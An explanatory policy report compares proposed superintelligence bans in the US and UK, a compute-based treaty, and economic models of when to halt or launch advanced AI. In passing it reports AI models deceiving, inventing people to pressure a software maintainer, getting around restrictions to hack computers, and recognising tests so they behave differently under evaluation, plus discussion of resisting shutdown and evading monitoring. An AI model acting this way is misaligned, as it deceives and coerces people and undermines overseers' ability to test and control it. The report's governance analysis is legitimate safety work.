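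| | Compared with humans | Breadth | Other systems covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, 3 September | "match or exceed", or "can easily be modified" to do so | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | Able to disempower humanity, including by "overthrowing or undermining" the US government |
| Press release, 3 September | "surpass" | Not specified | Able to overthrow governments, or with abilities "like subverting shutdown commands" |
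| Press release, 23 September | "exceeds" | "most domains" | Able to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |

The change from "match or exceed" to "exceeds" is large. Researchers generally call AI that matches humans across most mental tasks artificial general intelligence (AGI) and distinguish it from superintelligence, as Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* explains. The 3 September summary would therefore have banned AGI under the name of superintelligence.

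Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator tests a model on 100 kinds of mental work, and it does better than an ordinary adult on 40 and equally well on 30. The summary's definition covers the model because it matches or exceeds the adult on 70, which is surely a broad range. The definition of 23 September doesn't, because the model exceeds the adult on only 40. None of the three descriptions specifies which humans to use, so the regulator could instead compare the model with leading specialists. It might then do better on 10 and equally well on 15, and whether it met the summary's definition would depend on whether 25 out of 100 is a broad range.

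The sponsors want a new federal department to supervise "the destruction of artificial superintelligence". Companies that break the law would face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison. On a broad reading of the summary, officials would have to destroy models that people already use at work every day.

The bill as introduced is closer to the later release. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes it as covering systems that exceed human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. These criteria are much closer to what the sponsors fear.

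The bill also has a separate pause on "advanced" AI, which doesn't depend on the definition of superintelligence. According to Stan, it applies to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, while Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*, says "more than" 10^25. The European Union uses the same threshold, but only to impose extra duties, whereas this bill would require the work to stop.

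The pause would end once the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. The president chooses the heads of federal departments, so a president who disliked the law could prolong the pause, perhaps unintentionally, by leaving the posts empty.

Casar also described a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. If this is an outright ban, it may be the broadest part of the bill, because existing systems can already deceive humans. Mythos 5 invented people in July to pressure a software maintainer, and much weaker chatbots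 can bluff in a card game.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the banned traits. The objection is fair, since Sanders and Casar state in their 23 September release that models have got around restrictions to hack into computers, can create new viruses and can automate AI research. But Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign that officials should watch for. Treating it that way would be much milder and would leave most current models legal.

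### Hawley and Blumenthal's three characteristics

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had put forward a narrower definition a year earlier. Their bill, which appears in full in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), counts AI as superintelligence only if it has all of these characteristics, or if someone could easily modify it to have them:

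- It can operate autonomously and effectively for long stretches, in open-ended environments and in pursuit of broad objectives.
- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It could potentially modify or enhance its own functions in ways that might plausibly get around human control.

Sanders and Casar's summary repeats the phrase about human cognitive performance almost word for word, but makes that criterion sufficient by itself. Its definition would therefore cover a system like Bengio's Scientist AI, which answers questions as well as any expert but never acts on its own. Hawley and Blumenthal's autonomy requirement would exclude such a system, but because autonomy is easy to add, their phrase "can easily be modified" removes much of that protection.

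The definition of superintelligence matters less in this bill because nothing that meets it becomes illegal. If an official misjudged whether a model was close to superintelligence, the result would be a misleading report rather than a prison sentence. The Department of Energy would test models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and developers would have to supply their code, training data and weights on request. Anyone who released such a model without taking part in the testing programme would pay at least $1 million a day. Within 360 days the energy secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The programme would also develop options for dealing with superintelligence, including nationalisation.

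### The British draft

ControlAI wrote its British bill, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, with the help of a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The bill defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage the United Kingdom's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The bill avoids comparing AI with human minds.

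This definition doesn't need a single scale of intelligence, so it escapes the objection in Persuasion's reply to Miotti. It is hard to test, though, because nobody can safely find out whether a system could defeat the army. Most of the draft therefore concerns *precursors*, things that developers would need or produce on the way to superintelligence:

- **Resources**, chiefly computing power. Designated suppliers would keep a register of their customers, recording how much each one uses and, where known, for what purpose.
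- **Skills**, namely hacking, harmful manipulation of people, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other high-risk technology, in each case with little human direction. Developers would have to take precautions against improving them.
- **Accelerants**, which at first means automated AI research. The draft forbids people to pursue the goal of having AI do a substantial part of AI research while choosing its own aims or methods.

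The precautions would include filtering training data, not rewarding the listed skills during training, and watching for other abilities that might carry over to those skills. The minister would have to give Parliament evidence that the precautions were adequate and no more restrictive than necessary, and review that assessment at least every six months.

Under the draft, anyone who develops superintelligence intentionally, or with reckless disregard for the risk, could go to prison for life. A company could face a penalty of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Someone charged with doing it intentionally could not plead that the work was meant to bring benefits, that it followed a voluntary safety code or that it was a side project of other research. Individuals have a defence if they did not intend to take part in such work, could not reasonably have known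 that they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. The ban binds the Crown, so it would cover the British armed forces and intelligence services, whereas the EU's AI Act exempts military systems. It doesn't reach laboratories that work wholly abroad, so the draft also obliges the minister to seek an international agreement.

The central definition is fairly narrow, but the offence is much wider, because the draft treats any activity designed to materially improve a precursor skill as helping to develop superintelligence. It therefore covers work on programs that are nowhere near superintelligence. For example, a security firm might build a program that breaks into its clients' networks without human direction, to show them their weaknesses. Breaking in this way is a precursor skill, and the firm's good intentions would be no defence. On a literal reading, a fund that improved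 its automatic share-trading software could also commit the offence, since the skill of acquiring money includes controlling enough assets to buy services.

A company that improved such a skill by accident would have a better chance in court. If a new model was better at hacking because it was better at programming, as happened with Mythos Preview, the court would presume that the work carried a substantial risk. But the court would still have to decide whether the company had ignored the risk or gone ahead when a reasonable developer would have stopped.

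### A treaty based on computing power

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a halt led by the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about AI. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, but no inspector would need to apply that definition, because the main rules depend on training compute:

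| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval and monitoring, with approved methods only |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |

The upper limit is a tenth of the level that would trigger Sanders and Casar's pause. Two near-frontier models of 2025 also exceed it, DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous.

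Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each can do 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40% of that speed, all 16 would take about 18 days to perform 10^22 operations and about five years to perform 10^24. The owner of a small, unmonitored cluster could therefore easily train a model that needs approval, but could hardly train a prohibited one.

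Better algorithms would undo this limit. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year, then after two years the same 16 chips could train in about six and a half months a model that would previously have taken them five years. The proposal therefore also restricts research that makes general AI more capable or that would help people evade the inspectors. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden work, which would make it practical for governments to interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers.

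People could keep using existing models under the treaty, and companies could develop AI for particular applications, such as self-driving cars. But a limit on computing power does not separate narrow AI from general AI. The largest version of Evo 2, the DNA model, has 40 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the usual formula, the training took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, more than twice the limit. A successor of the same size would need an exemption, and officials would have to decide whether it was narrow enough to deserve one, a question of definition that the limit was meant to avoid.

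Scher and colleagues admit that their plan "forgoes beneficial AI capabilities". It would also cost industry money, end the American lead and create some openings for authoritarian rule, though they think fewer than the present course creates. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable. The general models available to people would stay roughly as they were when the treaty began, possibly for decades.

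Governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success and experts agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments would also want strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to develop superintelligence. These conditions are more detailed than those in the Statement on Superintelligence, but they still depend on experts agreeing.

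The proposal may also have come too late. Scher and colleagues wanted to stop before anyone had a model that could do a large part of AI research. Once such a model exists, governments have to control how people use it as well as what they train, which takes much more intrusive inspection. Evidence from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 suggests the leading companies are at least approaching that point.

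### Four test cases

A good definition should allow harmless systems and cover dangerous ones, including those that do not look like a single brilliant machine. The table shows how the drafts handle four difficult cases. For Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, "covered" means only that officials would classify the system as superintelligence.

| | Sanders–Casar summary | Sanders–Casar ban as introduced | Hawley–Blumenthal | British draft | Treaty |
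|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman only in mathematics | Probably allowed | Allowed | Not covered | Probably allowed | Prohibited above 10^24 operations |
| Frontier model of late 2026 | Probably banned | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed, and hard to improve legally | Existing model allowed, successor prohibited |
| Several narrow systems working together | Banned if they could disempower humanity | Banned if they could disempower humanity | Unclear | Banned if they could defeat the authorities | Allowed if each is small enough |
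| Safe model that someone could make dangerous | Banned if the change is easy | Apparently allowed until someone changes it | Covered if the change is easy | Depends on whether the developer was reckless | Small changes hard to detect |

#### A model superhuman only in mathematics

No definition that compares AI with people across many fields covers this model, which seems right. But Sanders and Casar's separate pause and the treaty would both stop a large model of this kind, because they count computing operations regardless of what the model is learning. The case is somewhat artificial, since the mathematical results of 2026 came largely from general models. To allow more such results, a law would need an exception for a general model that a laboratory keeps offline and uses only for proofs. The British draft has no such exception.

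#### A current frontier model

A model such as Claude Fable 5.2 writes, translates and programs at least as well as most adults, so the summary of 3 September probably covers it. Whether the bill as introduced covers it depends on which humans the court chooses for comparison. Hawley and Blumenthal's definition raises the same problem. Its other two characteristics would be fairly easy to meet, because agents already work alone for many hours and the words "potentially" and "plausibly" loosen the self-modification test.

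The answer is clearer under the disempowerment test. According to Outlook India, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that current systems are not good enough at evading monitoring, planning over long periods and resisting shutdown for people to lose control of them. That finding is from early in the year, before the July incidents, but nobody has since shown that a model could disempower humanity.

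Under the British draft, precursor skills count only if a system can exercise them "independently", but the definition of superintelligence lacks that word. If a hostile government stole a copy of Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards and used it to shut down police computers across Britain, a court might conclude that the model could make the police ineffective and therefore met the definition, even though people had directed every attack. ControlAI could fix this by adding "independently" to the definition of superintelligence.

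#### Several narrow systems working together

A simple scheduler could pass work between three programs, one that finds software flaws, one that writes persuasive messages and one that trades shares. Each program would be well below human level at most things, so comparing them with human cognition works poorly. Hawley and Blumenthal define an "AI system" as a particular model, program or tool, which suggests judging each program separately. But they define superintelligence as a kind of "artificial intelligence", which they treat more loosely as a technology, so a court could also judge the group as a whole.

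Definitions based on power work better, because whether a group of AIs can defeat the authorities has a definite answer. Sanders and Casar's later release refers to "an AI", but this matters little because American and British courts normally read a singular word in a statute as including the plural.

The treaty is weakest when a developer spreads computation across several models, each below the limit. For example, a developer could train ten models with 9 × 10^23 operations each, using nine times the limit in total. Each model would still need approval, however, so inspectors who compared the applications might notice the pattern.

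#### A model that becomes dangerous later

The phrase "can easily be modified" makes the original developer responsible for what others could do with a model. That is sensible when the developer publishes the weights, but no draft gives a measure of "easily". O'Brien and colleagues found that a little further training defeats many safeguards, and a judge could reasonably call that an easy modification.

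Neither Stan's account of the introduced bill nor the release of 23 September mentions easy modification. Without that phrase, blame might fall only on the person who made the final change, who could be anonymous and abroad. Britain's recklessness test seems a better compromise, because it depends on what the developer knew and which precautions it took. The treaty's inspectors would probably miss the change, since they look for clusters of more than 16 chips.

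### Whether the term is too vague for a criminal law

People who want to ban superintelligence don't agree on what it is. The 2025 statement describes it as outperforming all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while Sanders and Casar specify only "most domains". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, which is trying to build it, has defined it as AI that surpasses human intelligence "in every way". Outlook India notes that there is no agreed technical threshold.

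After his speech at the United Nations, Trump added to the confusion with an executive order requiring federal agencies to use "super intelligence" for AI in general. According to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), he has since said that the Securities and Exchange Commission will make the term mandatory too. Congress can still define its own terms in a statute, so this would not change the legal scope of a ban. But it could change how voters understand a ban if they come to use the same term for the assistant on their phone.

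Vagueness is a more serious fault in a criminal law than in a campaign. Landes points out that Sanders and Casar's definition would have to survive constitutional scrutiny, and American courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't give people fair warning of what it forbids. Supporters of a ban can reply that many laws use imprecise terms. The Sherman Act of 1890 punishes agreements "in restraint of trade" with up to ten years in prison, and in 1913 the Supreme Court rejected the argument that the act was too vague to be a criminal law.

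A 2015 Supreme Court decision is less encouraging. The Court struck down a rule that lengthened sentences for people with past crimes involving a "serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had been applying the rule to an imagined typical version of each crime rather than to what the defendant had done. A ban on AI that *could* disempower humanity would also ask judges to assess something that hadn't happened. Decades of prosecutions made the Sherman Act clearer, but learning what superintelligence means in the same way would be dangerous, because the examples would have to be built first.

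Regulators could reduce the problem by publishing tests and pass marks in advance, much as a legal limit on blood alcohol gives drivers more warning than a rule against being drunk. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64* describes a paper by a large group, including Bengio and the AI critic Gary Marcus, that proposes a measurable definition of AGI. The group divided human cognition into ten areas and scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at just under 60% of the level of a well-educated adult. This measures AGI, not superintelligence, and someone would still have to choose the score at which a model became illegal. But developers could at least check their models against a published limit before they risked prosecution.

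Regulators could also act on precursors to superintelligence, as ControlAI proposes. Officials can count chips and test a model's skill at hacking without agreeing on what superintelligence is. Casar told reporters that the American bill likewise targets a precursor, recursive self-improvement, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Targeting precursors is the better reply to the charge of vagueness, but useful AI has the same precursors.

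### Whether a ban would stop all improvement

The think tank ITIF, which put campaigners against killer robots on its list of Luddites, responded to Sanders and Casar's bill the day they announced it (ITIF, 2026). Its president, Daniel Castro, called "banning advances in artificial intelligence" a profound mistake, arguing that better systems could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. Casar has replied that the bill would not pause all AI and that he is also excited about medical breakthroughs.

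Castro's description fits some parts of the bill better than others. When he wrote, the sponsors were proposing to ban AI that could match humans across a broad range of tasks, which would have left general models little room to improve. The later wording leaves them more room. The pause would stop progress on the largest models for as long as it lasted, including any that would have helped find new drugs. It would not affect most narrow medical software, such as a mammogram reader, which takes far less than 10^25 operations to train.

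Some people who build these models would accept the loss. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* reports that current employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, Google DeepMind software engineer Swante Scholz, was speaking personally and thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path.

How much improvement a ban prevents depends mainly on how far below superintelligence lawmakers draw the line. If they draw it at superintelligence itself, companies can keep improving general models for some time. But developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, so the first evidence of a violation might be a finished superintelligence. A line at 10^24 operations, or at any material gain in hacking skill, gives officials time to act, but it also stops a lot of useful AI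 that may never have been dangerous, including some that the ban's supporters say they want to keep. Better methods of predicting a model's abilities would let lawmakers safely move the line closer to superintelligence.

The British government has declined to back ControlAI's bill but is exploring narrower measures. Several parts of the draft could work without the ban or a definition of superintelligence. They would let ministers require suppliers to register large users of computing power, send inspectors to test a model, or order a company to stop an activity when a model's ability in hacking or weapons design approached a dangerous level. Such an order could last up to six months and be renewed.

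Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised Sanders and Casar for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach", Roll Call reported. Their bill is in committee in both chambers, as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538. Both versions lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce it and could then specify which humans a model has to exceed.

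## Targeted limits compared with general halts

Sanders and Casar's bill combines a targeted limit with a general halt. Its ban covers only superintelligence, while its pause would stop every model above a certain size, regardless of purpose. The next Congress could pass either measure without the other.

In an example with invented numbers, unrestricted AI brings benefits worth 100 and an expected harm of H, the size of a possible catastrophe multiplied by its probability. A targeted limit keeps 90 of the benefits and prevents half of the expected harm. A general halt prevents nine-tenths of the harm but keeps only 30 of the benefits, mostly from systems people already use. Having no limits is best if H is below 20, a targeted limit is best between 20 and 150, and a halt is best above 150. If the targeted limit prevented only a fifth of the harm, a halt would be best once H passed about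 86. The two camps disagree about H, and also about how much benefit each kind of rule would keep and how much harm it would prevent.

### The case for targeted limits

Supporters of targeted limits argue that a ban on using AI to read employees' emotions deprives the public of almost nothing, whereas a halt gives up every improvement in general models for as long as it lasts. Critics reply that a limit strict enough to prevent a catastrophe would also sacrifice major benefits, because the models that design proteins and prove theorems are among the best at hacking. Developers can avoid part of this loss by releasing a restricted version of a model, and Anthropic's filters now block far fewer harmless requests than they did at first. But filters don't restrict what a model does inside the company that built it.

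A targeted rule can also be strict where the danger is high and light elsewhere, as the precautions for gene splicing were. To write such a rule, officials have to know where the danger is, and some safety researchers doubt that anyone can reliably judge how dangerous a particular model will be. Officials can at least rank uses by danger without measuring it exactly. A mistake by an AI that runs a power grid will nearly always do more harm than a mistake by one that suggests recipes. Ranking models is harder because one model may do both jobs.

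Regulators who let people use a technology also find out what goes wrong with it. The economist Joshua Gans concludes that in many scenarios, holding people liable after a harm works better than restricting them beforehand, and that AI regulation should respond to new information. Irreversible harm is the obvious difficulty with this approach. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing AI, warns that governments may lock in bad rules if they act early and may no longer be able to do much if they act late. Defenders of targeted limits can answer that people learn mostly from small failures. For example, the attack on Hugging Face did limited harm, and OpenAI expanded its monitoring afterwards. Under a halt, researchers could still study existing models, but they would learn much less about how more capable ones behave.

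The last advantage of targeted limits is that companies are more likely to obey a rule that lets them carry on with most of their business, and governments are more likely to sign a treaty that requires little sacrifice. Broad bans are popular too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites a Future of Life Institute poll in which 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. More than 70 British members of parliament and peers have urged the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban, according to The Jakarta Post. But people can support a ban in a poll without giving anything up, while a company that obeys a halt loses its next product. If governments had the time, targeted limits on AI could be a first step towards stricter ones, as the partial cut in CFCs was.

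### The case for a general halt

People who want a general halt think targeted limits fail because training improves many abilities together, so a rule against one ability either restricts others or doesn't work. Data filtering has worked in biology, which shows that this argument is too sweeping, but nobody has done the same for hacking or for a tendency to evade control. A halt also needs a boundary, and a limit on training compute would catch some harmless scientific models. Supporters of a halt accept this because they can at least say where the boundary is.

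They also distrust safety tests. If testers run a model 3,000 times and see no dangerous act, they can be 95% confident only that such acts happen in fewer than about 1 run in 1,000, since the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. If customers then run the model a million times a day, it could do something dangerous up to 1,000 times a day. This estimate also assumes that the model behaves the same way outside the tests, which is doubtful now that models often identify a situation as a possible test.

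Imperfect tests are still worth having. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) models a test that a system fails with a probability equal to its true chance of causing a catastrophe. If nobody improves the system between tests, one with an 80% risk passes three in a row less than 1% of the time, one with a 20% risk 51% of the time, and one with a 10% risk 73% of the time. Tests like these would catch a terrible system but couldn't reliably separate a 10% risk from a 20% risk, and most advocates of a halt would find either intolerable.

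Another argument is that officials can verify a simple rule more easily. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors find AI chips through sales records, power consumption, spot inspections and whistleblowers, then move them into monitored buildings. Counting chips takes less judgement than deciding whether a model is deceptive. But *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, lists other requirements for a verifiable halt, including hardware that detects forbidden training and close tracking of new chips. The rule also stays simple to check only until the most dangerous systems exist. After that, inspectors would have to monitor what people ran, even on small clusters.

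The remaining argument is that companies have the money and a strong motive to weaken any rule that restricts them, and a detailed rule gives them many provisions to target. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take safety precautions and be able to shut the models down. The governor vetoed it after heavy lobbying, and its replacement, SB 53, mainly requires disclosure. The European Union has postponed many of its duties for high-risk systems. The United States planned a 90-day review of new models but reduced it to a voluntary 30-day review.

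This record shows that AI rules tend to get weaker, but not that a halt would hold up better. Companies would lose more under a halt, so they would fight it harder, and no large country has passed one to compare. The stronger argument for a halt is that people would notice if it were weakened. Raising a limit from 10^24 to 10^25 operations takes a public decision, whereas an agency can become lenient case by case without outsiders noticing.

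A halt can also fail by lasting too long. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most proposals plan for an end, because broad restrictions give up many possible benefits. Bostrom worries that a halt might become a permanent ban anyway, particularly if a political movement had made the idea of superintelligence shameful.

### What the lost growth is worth

How much a halt gives up is partly a question for economics. Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which a journal published in 2024, weighs faster growth against the risk of extinction. In his simpler model, AI raises consumption by g a year and has a probability δ each year of killing everyone. Using it for another year is worthwhile as long as

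g ≥ δ × v

where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption per person. Americans consume about $40,000 a year each, and economists typically value a year of life at about $250,000, so v is about 6. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% risk, the gain is 10% and the cost is 1% × 6, or 6%, so it is worth starting. As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose by dying and need extra goods less. They should stop when v reaches 10.

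How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, v is 6 plus the natural logarithm of consumption, with today's consumption set to 1. It reaches 10 when consumption has grown by a factor of e^4, or about 55. At 10% growth this takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. If each doubling instead adds half as much wellbeing as the one before, v is 7 times consumption, minus 1, and reaches 10 when consumption has grown by 57%.

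| Wellbeing added by each doubling of consumption | Years of using AI | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the last | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| Half of the last | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| A quarter of the last | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

With a yearly risk of 2%, the loss at the start is 12%, which is more than the gain, so the best choice in every row is never to use AI. The best choice changes at a yearly risk of about 1.7%. Jones made up both the 1% and the 2% for illustration, and nobody can measure the real risk accurately enough to tell whether it is above or below 1.7%.

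Longer lives change the highest risk worth taking much more than faster growth does. In Jones's second model, people take a one-time risk of extinction when they adopt AI. Without AI, people live for 100 years on average. Adopting it raises consumption growth from 2% to 10% a year. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| Wellbeing added by each doubling of consumption | AI brings growth only | AI also doubles life expectancy |
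|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same as the last | 35% | 57% |
| Half of the last | 4.9% | 29% |
| A quarter of the last | 1.9% | 26.5% |

In the lower two rows, consumption can raise wellbeing only up to a limit. In the middle row, even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1%. Curing disease has no such limit, since extinction and disease both take away years of life. Someone who gives more weight to the future accepts less risk if AI brings only growth, but far more if it also lengthens lives, because many future generations would live longer too.

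The 29% figure comes from comparing a world with the risky AI and longer lives to a world with neither. Targeted limits would change that comparison, because narrow AI and existing models could deliver some of the medical progress without the extra risk. Longer lives would then count in favour of the risky system only to the extent that they exceed what safer ones could achieve. By Jones's formula, if safer methods brought half of the fall in death rates, the highest acceptable risk would drop from 29% to about 18%. If they brought all of it, the figure would be about 4%.

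Jones leaves out safety research, which could make waiting worthwhile. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to cover pauses, then found a programming error in the results. In the corrected version, a pause is the best choice in some cases. Jones also counts a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and they should accept less risk than the tables show.

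### Adopting AI one sector at a time

A government could also let companies build AI but restrict where people use it. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new, faster-growing one. The new technology may turn out to cause a disaster, and if it does, some sectors that have switched won't be able to switch back. Every year without a disaster makes one less likely, so the best policy is to start with the sectors where harm would be smallest and add the others gradually.

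In the model's main example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, and the disaster would take 20 years on average to appear. Half of the sectors using the technology at that point could not switch back, and the damage in each would be one to five times its output. By Bayes' rule, 20 years without a disaster lower the 20% chance to about 8%, and 40 years lower it to about 3%. Under the best policy, the technology takes about 40 years to reach every sector if it grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. The better technology spreads more slowly because, in this model, a more capable technology also does more damage when it fails.

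In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies adopt a new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage it may cause. A tax for each sector, equal to the expected harm that companies ignore, would correct this. If officials don't know enough to set so many taxes, they can bar the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low and allow it in the rest. Acemoglu and Lensman point out that the EU's AI Act already sorts uses by risk in roughly this way.

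The result supports targeted limits, though much stricter ones than any government has adopted. It depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that some harm is irreversible, because otherwise companies could try the technology everywhere and drop it if it failed. The second is that society learns about the danger at the same speed however few sectors use the technology. This strengthens the case for waiting, since waiting then doesn't delay learning. But if people learn about AI's dangers mainly by using it, as supporters of targeted limits claim, slow adoption also slows learning. Acemoglu and Lensman leave that case for later work.

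The model also has limited relevance to superintelligence. Under its assumptions, a disaster harms only the sectors that use the technology, so keeping AI out of hospitals and courts makes people safer. Those restrictions would not protect anyone from a system that escaped its developer's laboratory during testing.

### When to launch a superintelligence

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom asks when people should launch a superintelligence, assuming a safe one would cure ageing. He compares the launch to a risky operation on a patient who will die without it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If a successful launch gave everyone the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. Launching at once would then lengthen the average life unless the chance of killing everyone exceeded 97%. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the limit would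 be 33%.

Those figures compare launching now with never launching. Safety research makes waiting more attractive, but people die in the meantime. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay for various starting risks and speeds of progress, of which these are a selection:

| Yearly fall in risk from safety research | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
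| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waits are longest when research makes slow but steady progress and the danger is great. If research is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it achieves almost nothing, there is often little point in waiting.

The model is willing to accept a lot of danger at the moment of launch. Its equations imply that people should go ahead when the risk has fallen to

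(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. For the 10% row this comes to about 19%, or nearly one chance in five of killing everybody.

This is partly because Bostrom turns 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5% a year. But he also says that about 170,000 people die each day, which is about 0.75% of the world's population a year. Most people alive today won't die for decades, so far fewer people would die during a short delay than the 2.5% rate implies. Using 0.75% in the formula lowers the acceptable risk at launch from 19% to about 6%, which takes considerably longer to reach.

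Bostrom's moral assumption that only people alive now count matters even more. He leaves future generations for another paper. If their lives count too, extinction is a far greater loss than a delay, and waiting a long time to remove a small risk can be worthwhile. The answer also changes if people care less about the distant future. If they discount it by 3% a year, the best choice for a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year switches from launching now to waiting 29 years.

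Bostrom infers that old, sick and poor people should generally want an earlier launch, because they have less to lose by gambling. Some older people strongly disagree. Häggström, who is 58 and fears dying in an AI catastrophe before 65, replied to the paper in *full speed ahead*, calling the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

Bostrom advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the system quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before fully deploying it. He expects safety research to progress fastest during that pause, because researchers could finally study the system itself. If the pause came too early, people might conclude that pausing is pointless, or better chips and algorithms could accumulate and cause a sudden jump when it ended. These are reasons against a general halt now. But a late pause would work only if the developer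 still controlled the system and somebody could make all the other developers wait too. Governments would have to prepare for that years in advance, for instance by finding out where the chips are.

### The argument from foreign rivals

The most common practical objection to restricting AI is that other countries would keep developing it. Advanced AI may bring a decisive military and economic advantage. If one country stops, its closest rival takes the lead, and the technology still arrives, perhaps under a less careful and less free government. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank quoted by Roussel and colleagues, said a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It noted that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a plan to build superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence*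 (2025) gives the same warning about North Korea, terrorists and criminals.

The point about criminals is weak for now, because building a leading model costs far more than they could easily pay. China, however, is a real competitor. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. The group thinks the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

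A country acting alone could therefore tolerate a halt of several months, and perhaps a year, which could be useful. In the main scenario of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a company that puts all its computing power into safety research halves the monthly danger every 2.9 months, so a year halves it about four times. The scenario relies on the AI Futures Project's judgement of how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. The objection would be close to decisive against a halt lasting decades if only the United States adopted it, unless the American example persuaded others or the rival also feared the technology.

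Many limits don't slow the leading country. Europe's ban on using AI to infer workers' emotions gives China no advantage in building frontier models, and neither does a duty to report accidents. Rules that protect model weights from theft help the leader stay ahead. But a targeted ban on AI systems that improve themselves could make a country lose its lead if its rivals allowed them. The argument that limits let rivals overtake therefore applies to any one-sided rule that slows a country by more than its lead, whether the rule is targeted or general.

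If the United States and China both agree to stop, the worry becomes that one of them will cheat. Scher and colleagues want each country to be able to verify the other's compliance by its own means, and they want nearly every other country to join. They estimate that the next country would catch up in about six months if the United States halted alone, and in perhaps a couple of years if only the United States and China halted.

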